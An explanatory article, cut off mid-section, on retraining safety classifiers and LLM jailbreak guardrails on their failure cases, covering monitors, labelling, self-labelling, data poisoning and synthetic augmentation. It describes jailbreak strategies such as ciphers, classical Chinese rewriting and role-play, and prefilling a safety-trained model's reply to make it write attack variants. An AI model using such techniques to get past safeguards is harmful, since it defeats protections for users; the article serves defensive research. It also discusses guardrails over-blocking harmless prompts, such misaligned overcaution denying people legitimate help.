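# Retraining Safety Classifiers on Their Failure Cases: Robustness Gains and Reproducibility

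## How a monitor's rejected inputs become training data

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels an input or an output as safe or unsafe. Companies use these models to block requests to chatbots for dangerous help, and engineers build related ones into cars and drones to detect camera images that are too poor to act on. All of them make mistakes. To correct these, engineers can collect the inputs a classifier got wrong, label them correctly, produce similar examples with a generative model, and train the classifier further on the result. The new version replaces the old one and the process repeats, so engineers call it a retraining loop. They aim for robustness, meaning that the classifier still labels inputs correctly when they are unfamiliar, damaged or designed to fool it. It is useful to know how much robustness the loop adds and whether another team following the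 same steps would get the same classifier.

A safety monitor watches a running system and blocks some of its inputs or outputs, or treats them as unreliable. It can be a safety classifier or a simple rule, such as a limit on image brightness. The retraining loop depends on whether the monitor and the classifier are separate.

### Perception and moderation

In driving and drone flight, the monitor is usually separate from the main model, a neural network that identifies what is in the camera image, such as a pedestrian or a speed limit. Engineers add the monitor because this network can be wrong with high confidence. In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) define such a monitor as a component outside the network that leaves the network unchanged and raises an alert based on the network's inputs, internal layers or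 outputs. The response to an alert depends on the vehicle. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) list handing control to a human driver and emergency braking as the usual responses, but note that a handover is hazardous when there is no time to react and emergency braking is hazardous on a highway.

A monitor of this kind has to work without the right answer, because the correct sign label isn't available while the car is driving. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) therefore prepare training labels in advance. They degrade images of German traffic signs with effects such as haze and blur at many strengths, and measure how accurate an existing sign classifier remains on each degraded set. They then assign each set a safety level based on that accuracy.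 For instance, accuracy above 90% might mean normal operation, and accuracy below 20% an emergency stop. The monitor is a second model that learns to predict the safety level from the image alone.

A monitor can be as simple as a set of rules about brightness and blur, like the one Kaakai and Raffi (2023) describe in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* for a Renault plant where an image classifier judges welds. Their design also includes the kind of store a retraining loop needs, one that continuously collects operational data for later analysis away from the production line.

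In language model moderation, a safety classifier called a guardrail both screens the model's traffic and determines what to block. The detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow et al., 2025) is typical. It classifies each prompt as benign or malicious before the chatbot receives it, and it targets jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a chatbot's safety training. If a guardrail passes a harmful prompt, only the chatbot's own training can prevent a harmful response. If it blocks a harmless prompt, which is called over-blocking, a user with an ordinary question gets no answer.

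A perception team has two models it could retrain, the image classifier and the monitor (if the monitor is a trained model), whereas a moderation team has only one. The same image can be a failure for one of the perception team's models and a success for the other.

### Rejected inputs and failure cases

Rejected inputs and failure cases are different sets of data, though they are easy to confuse. A rejected input is one the monitor turned away, rightly or wrongly. A failure case is one the classifier got wrong, as determined by a later label.

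*Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2020) describes an algorithm that separates the monitor's mistakes from the network's. Whenever the monitor warns about an image, a human supplies the true class. If that class matches the network's prediction, the warning was wrong and the monitor may need adjusting. If it doesn't, the warning was right and the image is useful for training the network. Across five small image datasets, between 67% and 81% of the monitor's warnings were correct on average. The network had classified the remaining 19% to 33% of rejected images correctly.

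When a guardrail makes the opposite error and passes a harmful prompt, there is no rejection to store. Invented counts for one day of a guardrail's traffic illustrate this. They assume that somebody later labelled every prompt, which no real team can afford.

| True label | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 (false positives) | 9,801 (true negatives) | 9,900 |

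The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the guardrail blocks, here 99 / 9,900 = 1%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs that it passes, here 10 / 100 = 10%. (Many papers instead report the true positive rate, which is one minus the false negative rate.) Although the false positive rate is only 1%, 99 of the 189 blocked prompts were harmless, because harmless prompts far outnumber harmful ones. Of the day's 109 failure cases, the rejected prompts include the 99 false positives but not the 10 harmful prompts that the guardrail passed. The rejected prompts are therefore a biased sample of failures, and a team that retrained on them alone would have many examples of over-blocking and none of missed harm.

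The two rates also trade off against each other. A guardrail scores each prompt and blocks those above a threshold, so raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless prompts but lets more harmful ones through. A false negative rate therefore means little unless the false positive rate is reported with it. Piet and colleagues report false negative rates at false positive rates as low as 0.1%, at which the guardrail in the table would block about ten harmless prompts a day.

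The same arithmetic applies to perception monitors, but researchers disagree about which images count as positives. Some count any image that looks unlike the training data, an approach called out-of-distribution detection. Ferreira and colleagues prefer to count the images the network gets wrong, since it can handle many unusual images correctly and fail on some ordinary ones. When LNE, a French testing body, ran the Renault weld monitor on 11,000 images, the monitor caught 90% to 100% of the noisy ones, depending on the type of noise, and 21% to 32% of its alarms were false. That test counted every noisy image as a positive, whether or not the classifier had misjudged the weld, so anyone retraining the classifier would still need to check which of the correct alarms were failure cases.

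### The loop in six steps

Suppose a car's camera photographs a 30 km/h sign half covered in wet snow. The classifier outputs "80". The monitor rejects the image, and the car falls back on the limit stored in its map.

1. Collect. The car saves the photograph together with the classifier's output, the monitor's score and the time, and uploads them later. A moderation team has to sample the traffic that passed as well. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) describes how one production system does this: engineers draw a large random batch of traffic, mask personal data and score everything with the current model, then pick some items for labelling at random and others from among the high scores.

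2. Label. A person enlarges the photograph and writes "30". Only now is it a failure case for the classifier and a correct rejection by the monitor. If the classifier had output "30", the same photograph would have been a false alarm.

3. Augment. One photograph is very little to learn from. A generative model produces, say, 200 variants with the snow on the other side of the sign, or at dusk, or with a dirty lens, and each should still show a 30 sign. This is generative augmentation, and some loops do without it. Lukina and colleagues train only on original images.

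4. Fine-tune. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The engineers mix the snowy signs with older images, because a network that trains on snow alone can lose its accuracy on clean signs, a loss known as forgetting.

5. Check. The new version has to output "30" on snowy signs that were not in its training data, and it has to do no worse on ordinary ones. The original photograph is useless for this, as the network has now trained on it.

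6. Redeploy. The new version goes out to the cars. If the monitor works by comparing the network's internal activity with a stored reference, it needs rebuilding too, and this can be the slower part. In one of the experiments by Lukina and colleagues, on a dataset of small colour photographs called CIFAR-10, retraining the network took about four minutes and retraining the monitor about forty.

The classifier may then identify the next snowy sign correctly. Or the monitor may keep rejecting such signs even though the classifier now handles them, in which case the car stores another photograph and the labeller finds that the rejection was a false alarm.

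### Why a classifier that stays the same gets worse

This labour is justified because a good classifier can get worse after deployment through distribution shift, a change over time in the inputs it receives compared with its training data. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained in summer that then has to detect people in winter coats. Fog and failing camera sensors have a similar effect. Vardal and colleagues add that accuracy can fall while the model's confidence stays high, so the drop may not show in the model's own scores.

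Some changes to inputs are deliberate. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to make a classifier err while the true label stays the same. For example, altering a few pixels can make a classifier mislabel a stop sign that any driver would recognise. Jailbreaks have the same purpose but are usually cruder, since the attacker rewrites the whole prompt, and people share the ones that work.

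Piet and colleagues measured how a jailbreak detector's miss rate changes over time, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Weekly retraining reduced the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, even though the detector supplied its own labels after the first month.

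The direction of that result is believable, but its size deserves some caution. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from a simulation. The researchers took 76 jailbreak texts from a website where users voted on them, and drew ten a day with a probability that depended on the votes. The same texts therefore recurred with different harmful requests attached, which favors a method that learns from last week's traffic. The researchers also assume that attackers do not know about the detector or adapt to it. The attacks are from 2023, which is a long time ago in this field.

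### The proposal to retrain on what the monitor rejects

In their survey, a 2024 preprint that a journal accepted in 2025, Ferreira and colleagues suggest retraining perception systems on the inputs that a monitor flags as unsafe. They build on existing industrial practice, in which companies store huge numbers of camera frames while the system runs, label them afterwards (by hand, with other sensors or with other models) and retrain. Collecting the flagged inputs, they write, "will have a positive long-term impact on the safety of the system". They also suggest keeping these inputs to test future systems.

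The idea is sensible, but the survey contains no experiment to support its prediction. The benefit depends largely on the monitor. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, 2021) tested three monitors on 79 datasets and found them no more accurate than a random one. Storing the frames that a random monitor rejects amounts to storing random frames. These could still serve as training data, but they would be no better chosen than what the companies already keep.

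The experiments by Lukina and colleagues come closer to testing whether a network can learn from a monitor's rejections. Their networks began with about half of the classes in each dataset and learned others from images that the monitor had rejected and a human had labelled. On traffic signs, the adapted network reached 87% accuracy, against 88% for a network trained on every class from the start. On CIFAR-10, it reached 54% against 79%. Training on a monitor's rejections can therefore work, sometimes nearly as well as full training. But the networks were learning new categories, which is easier to achieve than robustness to damaged or hostile images, and images from new categories made up about half of the stream. The human was also always available and always right. The retrained network served only to keep the monitor up to date and did not replace the original.

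Schotschneider and colleagues doubt that the loop suits perception. They call retraining to deal with new failures "impractical for deployed systems" and count it as a strength of monitors that the network and its certification stay unchanged. They offer little argument for this, but the point about certification is valid, because evidence that one network is safe does not automatically apply to its successor. Vardal and colleagues accept that drawback. In their scheme, the monitor also shows when conditions have changed so much that the safety case, the documented argument that the system is acceptably safe, no longer holds. Engineers then reassess the system and update the network where needed.

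Piet and colleagues note that a large chatbot's safety training often lags months behind the latest jailbreaks because retraining the chatbot is so expensive, whereas developers can update a guardrail, a small separate classifier, every week.

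## Choosing and labelling the failure cases

An update can correct only the mistakes in its training data, and in many loops that data comes from whatever the monitor rejected. An invented example shows roughly how many mistakes this leaves out. It is larger than the earlier example of a day of guardrail traffic and has a separate monitor.

### What the rejected inputs leave out

An image classifier gets 2% of 1,000,000 inputs wrong, which makes 20,000 errors. The monitor catches 60% of these errors, but it also wrongly rejects 5% of the 980,000 inputs that the classifier got right.

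| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong | 12,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Classifier right | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 61,000 | 939,000 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor rejects 61,000 inputs, of which 12,000, or about 20%, are errors. A team therefore has to label about five rejected inputs to find one failure case, compared with 50 inputs drawn at random from the whole stream or 117 drawn from the accepted inputs. It makes sense to start with the rejections, but the monitor accepts the other 8,000 errors, 40% of the total, so they never enter the loop.

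The monitor caught the 12,000 errors because of some feature that the missing 8,000 lacked, so the two groups probably differ, which makes the missing cases matter more. This is selection bias, meaning that the rule that picks the sample is related to the thing under study. Suppose that half of the 20,000 errors are snow-covered traffic signs and the other half are signs with slightly faded digits, which look ordinary. If the monitor catches 95% of the snowy errors and 25% of the faded ones, it collects 9,500 + 2,500 = 12,000. Snow then accounts for half of all errors but 79% of the stored failure cases.

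Suppose the team then retrains on this store, and the new version reads every snowy sign correctly but is no better at reading faded ones. On the same traffic it makes 10,000 errors, half as many as before, and the monitor catches 2,500 of them. A team that counted errors only among the inputs the monitor rejected would see a drop from 12,000 to 2,500 and report a 79% improvement. The monitor's catch rate has also fallen from 60% to 25%, although nobody changed the monitor.

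The remedy is to label a random sample of accepted inputs as well, as *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* does. In the first version of the example, 10,000 random labels from the accepted inputs would turn up about 85 errors, which is few training examples for that much labelling. But the labels would let the team estimate that the monitor missed between 6,300 and 9,700 errors. Labelling more rejected inputs could not provide that estimate, so a lopsided sample that is good for training can still be useless for measuring progress.

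All of this assumes a monitor that does much better than chance. One that rejected 61,000 inputs at random would collect about 1,220 errors instead of 12,000. The three image monitors that Ferreira tested did no better than chance overall, so teams should check that their monitor beats chance before they build a loop. One of the three raised an alarm when it reconstructed the input image poorly, another compared activity inside the network with the range recorded during training, and the third used the network's confidence in its answer. Ferreira scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (chance) to 1 (always right). The monitor in the example would score 0.32, while the best of the three reached 0.23 in the tests with unfamiliar classes of object.

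Scores varied widely around the overall result. The monitor based on reconstruction scored 0.81 on traffic signs in heavy snow and −0.28 on the same signs in thick fog, so a store filled by that monitor would contain many snow cases but be nearly useless for fog. The image classifier was also a small, old-fashioned network with about 100,000 parameters, and the same monitors might do better on a modern one.

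### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Those scores record whether a monitor detected that an image was out of distribution, not whether the classifier misclassified it. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have been testing monitors on the wrong task. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, and want monitors to reject whatever falls outside it.

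Rejecting an unusual image that the network would classify correctly only makes the system less available, whereas accepting an ordinary-looking image that it misclassifies lets an error through. In one illustration, researchers brightened a set of photographs until the network's accuracy had dropped by about 13 points. It still classified more than 80% of them correctly, so storing the whole set as failures would mislabel most of it.

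To find out how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which they could do because they knew which images came from the original test set and which they had altered or added. They ran it with two networks and 27 sets of unusual images. Images of unfamiliar classes should have been the easiest case, because the network misclassifies all of them by definition. Even so, in most of the experiments with these images, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network had made them on ordinary images. It missed a larger share when the unusual images were blurred, brightened or adversarially perturbed.

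The choice of target matters even if no real monitor comes near this ceiling, because it also affects which monitor looks best. When Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, the one that caught the most errors did not stand out on the usual out-of-distribution test, which uses unusual images. A team that chose its monitor from published out-of-distribution scores could easily pick one that collects fewer failure cases.

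Under their definition, scope is specific to one version of a network, so every update, including retraining, changes which inputs count as failures. The definition also affects which images should go into the monitor's own training data. One network in the study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out of the data used to fit a simple monitor took almost no extra effort and slightly raised the share of errors the monitor caught, from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision (the share of its alarms that were real errors) stayed at about 0.68.

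### Signals for collecting missed harm

A guardrail's most important errors are in the traffic it let through, which is far too much to read. Engineers need some signal for choosing a small part to inspect.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, use unfamiliarity. Their guardrail is a small language model that they developed with Transurban, a toll road operator whose customers ask a chatbot about invoices and payments. They trained it on about 19,000 short prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe. To judge how unusual a new prompt x is, the system first takes the model's internal representation of it, a list of numbers f(x). It then computes the distance to the average representation m of the safe training prompts, and again for the unsafe ones:

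d(x) = √[ (f(x) − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f(x) − m) ]

This is the Mahalanobis distance. C is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the training prompts vary in each direction, and dividing by it scales each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. Suppose the training prompts typically vary by 2 units in one direction and, independently, by 0.5 in another. A new prompt 2 units from the average has a distance of 1 if it deviates in the first direction and 4 if it deviates in the second.

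The system keeps the smaller of the two distances. A prompt counts as out of distribution and starts an update of the guardrail only if that distance exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at a percentile of the training prompts' distances, and got the best results with the 99th. About one in a hundred prompts that resemble the training data will therefore exceed it too, which would be about 10,000 in a million harmless messages from customers.

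The paper describes no step for labelling the flagged prompts. In live traffic, some unusual prompts will be harmless, such as a long complaint in a language the training data barely covers. Training the system to treat those as unsafe would make it over-block. The update experiment couldn't expose this problem because Yang and colleagues used only known jailbreaks that the trigger had already flagged correctly.

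*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second system, SESG, which the Chinese security company Sangfor uses to update its commercial guardrail. SESG also uses distance from the training data as a signal, but people are involved before the guardrail is updated. It handles new jailbreak techniques and new categories of harm separately. The researchers consider automatic detection of new techniques unreliable, so Sangfor's security staff collect them by hand from customer feedback, internal attack exercises, recent papers and online forums. Most new categories of harm are found through customer complaints. For example, a bank reported that the guardrail was allowing requests for help with gambling.

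To find categories that no customer has reported yet, SESG gives each conversation a novelty score. A separate embedding model turns the conversation x into a list of numbers φ(x), such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then finds the k most similar training examples x′, with k = 10, and averages their distances:

s(x) = (1/k) × Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A conversation's score is 1 minus its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours. An average of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1, while an average of 0.55 gives 0.45 and means the conversation is much more likely to be about something new. The threshold is again a 99th percentile, here of the scores that training examples get when the system compares each with all the others. The system recomputes the threshold after every retraining,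 so that a category the guardrail has learned no longer looks new.

The system then groups similar high-scoring conversations into clusters and sends only clusters of at least 30 to the security staff. They decide whether a cluster is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers talk about, or noise. Clustering matters because the threshold alone would pass about 1% of ordinary traffic. But the minimum size means the system ignores a serious harm if only 20 people have asked about it. A mistake on a familiar topic gets a low score however bad it is, for the reason Guérin and colleagues give. Ming and colleagues do not test the novelty score separately in their main results, so it is hard to tell how much it adds to what customer complaints already reveal.

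Piet and colleagues take a different approach, which they call active monitoring. It ignores what a prompt looks like and examines its effect on a chatbot:

1. An automatic moderation tool checks the chatbot's response to each prompt. If the response is harmless, the process ends there.
2. A language model separates the prompt into a harmful request and the text wrapped around it, which may be a jailbreak. It does this correctly about 95% of the time.
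3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the same wrapping, each from a different category of harm, and sends them to a small chatbot that would normally refuse them.
4. If the responses contain at least five categories of harm, the system counts the wrapping as a jailbreak.

The small chatbot sometimes ignores the new request and answers the original one again. All ten responses are then harmful, but they fall into one category. Counting categories instead of harmful responses keeps the system from mislabelling the prompt as a general-purpose jailbreak.

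The researchers decided against using their trained detector for the first step, because any prompt it missed would have been dropped immediately. They start from the response instead, so active monitoring misses different prompts than the detector does. It recovered about three quarters of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful response but that the detector had missed. Active monitoring still misses jailbreaks that work for only one request and attempts that fail, though failed attempts matter less. Piet and colleagues think it raises too many false alarms to retrain a detector automatically, and recommend using it to bring possible new attacks to human analysts.

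The one direct test of what happens when a signal misses a threat altogether comes from Ming and colleagues, who ran AdaptiveGuard on six new threats from Sangfor's traffic. Two of these were misinformation in ordinary language: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, and false advice that could get somebody hurt. AdaptiveGuard's trigger did not fire on either, so the guardrail never learned them and ended with F1 scores of 18.80 and 70.05 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of harmful inputs caught with the share of blocked inputs that were harmful, and is high only if both are.) The second score is only slightly above the 66.7 that a guardrail would get by blocking everything in a test set that is half harmful.

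Ming and colleagues, who ran this comparison, also built the rival system and chose the threats. They were generous to AdaptiveGuard in some respects. Where its trigger did respond, it flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples, but they let it train on the whole batch. They have also released their test sets, so others can check the scores. The explanation is plausible but can't be complete. A trigger that looks for odd prompts has little to detect when a false claim appears in a trivial question about hot pot, but requests for help with gambling are also in ordinary language, and the trigger did respond to those.

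### Human labels, language model judges and self-labels

Each of these signals produces candidates, and a candidate becomes a failure case only when a person or an automated system labels it. Human labels are the usual standard of correctness, but they are slow to produce and reflect only the question the labellers had in mind. To build their dataset, Piet and colleagues started with 2,674 prompts that an earlier public collection had listed as jailbreaks. They found that only 938 were general-purpose jailbreaks of the kind they wanted to detect. Many of the others were long role-playing stories or prompts written for a single purpose. The earlier collectors hadn't designed their labels for training a detector, so much of the disagreement was about definitions. A classifier retrained on the original labels would have learned the wrong boundary.

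The same researchers found errors in the opposite direction in a set of chatbot conversations that they wanted to use as harmless examples. They generated a response to each prompt, manually reviewed the roughly 1,200 prompts that produced harmful responses, and found 54 jailbreaks. This check would have missed any jailbreak that failed to produce a harmful response, leaving it in the harmless set.

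Language models can label much faster, but a general question such as "is this harmful?" often misses the relevant distinction. A betting guide and a warning against gambling share most of their vocabulary, and Ming and colleagues report that a general-purpose judge tends to flag both or clear both. In SESG, the security staff therefore write down what counts as harmful at the start of a round. Helping somebody bet, cheat or take up gambling is harmful, while discussing gambling as a social problem isn't. The system turns this text into two sets of instructions for a language model. With one set, the model looks for innocent examples among those labelled harmful, and with the other, it looks for disguised harm among those labelled harmless.

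The security staff define the boundary once, and the judge model applies it thousands of times. Defining it and the rest of the preparation take about two hours per round. The judge checks newly generated training examples here, not live traffic. Its instructions stay the same if the system has to regenerate the examples, so the boundary doesn't change between attempts. If the staff defined the boundary badly, the judge would consistently repeat their mistake. The main results don't report how often the judge agrees with the staff.

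Automatic judges also make errors, which add up at scale. Piet and colleagues compared several tools for recognising harmful responses and chose the most accurate, but it still flagged 1.14% of harmless responses, some of them apparently because they contained words like "wound" or "abuse". At that rate, a million harmless responses would produce 11,400 false alarms. A judge may also have the same gaps as the classifier it is supposed to correct, leaving the attacks that both miss undiscovered. Ming and colleagues raise this objection to Lattice, another adaptive guardrail, which relies on an outside classifier to find what it has missed.

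The cheapest method is self-labelling, in which the classifier's own verdicts serve as labels for its next version. With this method a loop can't collect any failure cases, because no later label ever contradicts the verdict. Self-labelling can nevertheless help a classifier follow gradual change. The standard training rule shows both why it helps and how it can reinforce errors. Let p be the probability of harm that the classifier assigns to a prompt, and let y be the label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Training on that prompt pushes the classifier's score for it by an amount proportional to

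y − p

Self-labels always push a score further towards the side it is already on. If a slightly altered version of a known jailbreak has p = 0.8, the classifier labels it harmful. The push is 1 − 0.8 = +0.2, so the retrained classifier will be more confident that this variant and others like it are harmful. Repeating this every week lets the classifier follow a jailbreak through many small alterations. But if a completely new jailbreak has p = 0.3, the classifier labels it harmless. The push is −0.3, so the retrained classifier will be even less likely to catch it, whereas a human would label it harmful, for a push of +0.7.

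The same thing happens to whole groups of prompts. If a new attack appears in 200 prompts and the classifier catches 20, the next training set contains 180 harmful prompts marked harmless and 20 marked correctly, so the next version may miss those 20 as well.

In the experiments by Piet and colleagues, self-labelling worked as well as weekly human labelling if the detector had first trained on a month of human labels. With only a week of human labels first, the self-labelled detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 98.0% for a detector that was never updated and 99.8% for one retrained on human labels. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.3%, self-labelling did better than no retraining, by 97.3% to 95.5%. The researchers ran these comparisons only once. In the runs they did repeat, the never-updated detector's score had a margin of error of about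 two points, so the half-point difference between it and the self-labelled detector means little. The gap between self-labels and human labels is more convincing, partly because it widened when the researchers retrained less often.

They also tried to save computing time by retraining only on the half of the prompts about which the detector was least certain. This is often sensible when humans supply the labels, because the detector learns most from correct labels on uncertain cases. With self-labels, the share of jailbreaks caught fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the detector without updates, probably because the detector's own labels are least reliable on these prompts and the team had removed the easy, correctly labelled ones that would have outweighed the errors.

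### Keeping contaminated examples out

The wrong labels discussed so far were accidental, but a classifier retrained on public traffic also learns from people who want it to fail. *Rapid Poison* (2026) showed that attackers can contaminate the training set when a classifier is retrained on newly observed attacks.

The most direct defence is to have a person confirm a threat before any retraining begins. In SESG, security staff must examine a description of the threat and at least 30 examples before a round opens. Ming and colleagues could have automated this step, but they write that they deliberately keep the extra work because it makes the loop "hard to poison". They argue this from the design and don't report any attempt to poison the loop. In AdaptiveGuard, by contrast, a single unusual prompt is enough to start an update.

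The staff confirm only a few dozen examples. The system then expands these into about 4,000, most of which no human reads. If the staff approve an example that is convincing but subtly wrong, many of the generated examples would have the same flaw. Reviewers also get tired, and will probably check less carefully if they have to confirm examples several times a day rather than twice a month.

A second defence is to limit how much any one source can contribute. SESG's rule that a cluster needs 30 conversations guards against noise, but as described it does not require them to come from different users, so one persistent user could in principle supply all 30. If a team accepted at most three conversations per account, a cluster would need at least ten accounts before anyone reviewed it. The team could also cap the share of the training set that comes from any one customer, website or forum.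 Someone who controls many accounts can still get around such a limit, but doing so takes more effort and leaves more traces.

Such limits are useful even when nobody is attacking. If one bank sends 70% of a guardrail's traffic, its customers' way of writing will dominate the failure cases, and the retrained guardrail may do worse for everyone else. But a real threat sometimes comes from a single source at first, and a strict limit would delay the response to it. A sensible compromise is to let a single source trigger an alert to security staff at any time, and to apply the limit only to the training set.

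## Generating new examples from a few failures

Fine-tuning a classifier on only a few confirmed failures can teach it the wrong pattern, because a small set of examples usually shares many features, most of them unrelated to the harm. Suppose a classifier misses five prompts that each hide a request for malware inside a play script. All five are in English, run to about 300 words and mention computers. The retrained classifier can get all five right by blocking every play script, blocking every long prompt about computers, or memorising the five texts. It may still miss a script that asks about weapons, and it may start blocking harmless scripts from drama students.

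A generative model can break up these coincidences. It can put other harmful requests into a play script, reword the malware request, or write harmless play scripts that resemble the attack.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much this variety matters in *Rapid Response*. They started from one observed example of each attack strategy and trained a guardrail on 0 to 1,000 generated variants of each example. When there were fewer variants, they repeated examples to keep the training set the same size, so the improvement came from variety rather than more data. About 12% of attacks still succeeded when the guardrail had seen only copies of the original examples, compared with about 1.3% when it had seen the full set of variants.

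### A thousand variants of one attack

Peng and colleagues' procedure takes one or a few successful jailbreaks from each of six known strategies. Some strategies hide the request, for instance in a cipher or a coding task. Others escalate over several messages or fill the prompt with invented examples of a chatbot complying.

The researchers give a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of these jailbreaks and a different harmful goal. The model first summarises the jailbreak's strategy and then writes a new prompt that applies the strategy to the new goal. Because the model has had safety training and might refuse, the researchers write the opening words of its response. They make 1,000 attempts per strategy, spread evenly over many harmful goals.

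The resulting training set combines these variants with ordinary user queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Six observed attacks can produce up to 6,000 harmful examples.

Using a stronger generator helped less than generating more variants. Peng and colleagues compared generators with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. About 40% fewer attacks got past the fine-tuned guardrail with the strongest generator than with the weakest, though the improvement was uneven across the generators in between. They suggest that the variety of a model's output and how easily it can be made to write attacks also matter.

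The procedure is quick and needs little input, but its harmless examples are a weakness. Few ordinary queries contain a cipher, so the guardrail can learn to treat any cipher as an attack. A company might accept that for ciphers, but not for fiction or computer code, which many customers use innocently. Peng and colleagues checked for over-blocking and found that the fine-tuned guardrail blocked few extra harmless queries. However, those queries also came from WildChat, and the researchers acknowledge that the guardrail had probably adapted to that collection. The check could hardly have detected over-blocking of harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

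### Rewriting rules and imitation

SESG, the system that updates Sangfor's commercial guardrail, generates both attacks and harmless examples that resemble them. Ming and colleagues use one procedure for new jailbreak techniques and another for new categories of harm.

For a new technique, the input is a description, at least 30 examples, and a pool of more than 100,000 plainly worded requests that Sangfor's security staff have already labelled. About half of the pool is harmful. A language model works out a set of rewriting rules from the examples. One technique, for instance, disguises requests by putting them into classical Chinese, and the model derived four rules for it:

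- o₁ changes the vocabulary and grammar to classical Chinese.
- o₂ replaces explicit terms with metaphors and allusions.
- o₃ places the request in a literary or scholarly setting.
- o₄ varies surface features such as sentence length and polite expressions.

The system then picks a plain request s from the pool and applies several rules in turn, for example

x = o₄(o₂(o₁(s)))

The new example x gets the same label as s, because rewriting a request in classical Chinese should not change whether it is harmful.

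The new training set therefore takes only its form from the 30 examples. Its content comes from the pool, so it would still cover all ten of Sangfor's categories of harm even if all 30 examples were about explosives. The same rules also work on harmless requests, so the system can produce thousands of harmless questions in classical Chinese whose labels are already known.

A new category of harm has no unusual form to extract, so the language model imitates the examples directly. It varies the topic and framing within the category, such as moving from poker to baccarat for gambling. The harmless half consists of legitimate questions about the same subject. These labels are less reliable than inherited ones because they depend on the model following its instructions.

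Each procedure produces about 4,000 examples a round in about five hours. Half are harmful and half harmless, and each half is split between Chinese and English, except in the classical Chinese set, which has no English examples. Three language models write the examples, partly to vary the style and partly because a single model refuses too many of the requests. One of the three also writes a short justification for each label, and the guardrail learns to produce a justification along with its verdict.

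### Harmless examples that differ only in intent

An invented pair of prompts about tracking apps shows why Ming and colleagues want harmless questions on the same subject. The table adds an unrelated harmless prompt for comparison.

| Prompt asks | Mentions tracking apps | Aims to spy on someone | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to put a tracking app on a partner's phone without their knowledge | Yes | Yes | Harmful |
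| How to find out whether a partner has put a tracking app on your phone | Yes | No | Harmless |
| How long to boil an egg | No | No | Harmless |

Suppose the training data contains many prompts like the spying request and many like the one about eggs, but none from people who fear they are being tracked. The rules "block anything that mentions tracking apps" and "block anything that aims to spy" then fit the data equally well. The guardrail will probably learn the first rule, because a few words are enough to identify the topic, and it would then turn away someone who is being spied on. Adding a prompt from someone who fears being tracked rules out this shortcut, because the harmful and harmless prompts then share a topic and differ only in intent.

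For a new category of harm, SESG therefore draws all of its harmless examples from the same topic. For a new jailbreak technique, the harmful and harmless examples need to share the same form, so most of the harmless half consists of ordinary questions rewritten in the attacker's style. Between 20% and 30% are harder cases closer to the boundary.

Sangfor's guardrail had a problem of this kind with role-play, in which an attacker asks the chatbot to act out a character. The version in production at the end of March 2026 caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts in the researchers' test set, but it also blocked 66.9% of the harmless ones. It seems to have treated role-play itself as a sign of an attack. Training on more harmful role-play would have done little, because the guardrail already caught nearly all of it. After training on a batch that included harmless role-play, the guardrail blocked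 only 1.7% of harmless prompts and still caught 97.7% of harmful ones. Ming and colleagues did not run the same training without the harmless half, so the figures do not isolate that half's effect, but it is hard to see what else could have reduced over-blocking so much.

### Rewarding a generator for difficult examples

The generators described so far imitate known failures. A generator can also search for new ones if its training rewards it for text that the classifier gets wrong. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) tried this at Apple with a small, 300-million-parameter classifier in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*.

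Their input was a mixture of public safety datasets. They trained the classifier on it and computed its loss on every example, which is

loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the example's label. The loss is close to zero when the classifier is confident and agrees with the label, and it rises steeply when the classifier is confident and disagrees. They discarded the 20% of examples with the highest loss as probable labelling errors, and from the rest kept those with above-average loss. They then fine-tuned a larger language model on these difficult examples, had it write 10,000 new ones, and trained the classifier further on the output.

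Next, the researchers added reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of whatever earns a reward. The reward for each generated text was the classifier's loss on it, and the label was the kind of text they had asked for. This reward causes a problem. Suppose the generator is asked for a harmless prompt, so the system will label whatever it writes as harmless.

- It writes an obviously harmless prompt. The classifier gives "harmless" a probability of 0.95, so the reward is 0.05.
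- It writes a harmless prompt that is confusing. The classifier gives "harmless" a probability of 0.30, so the reward is 1.20.
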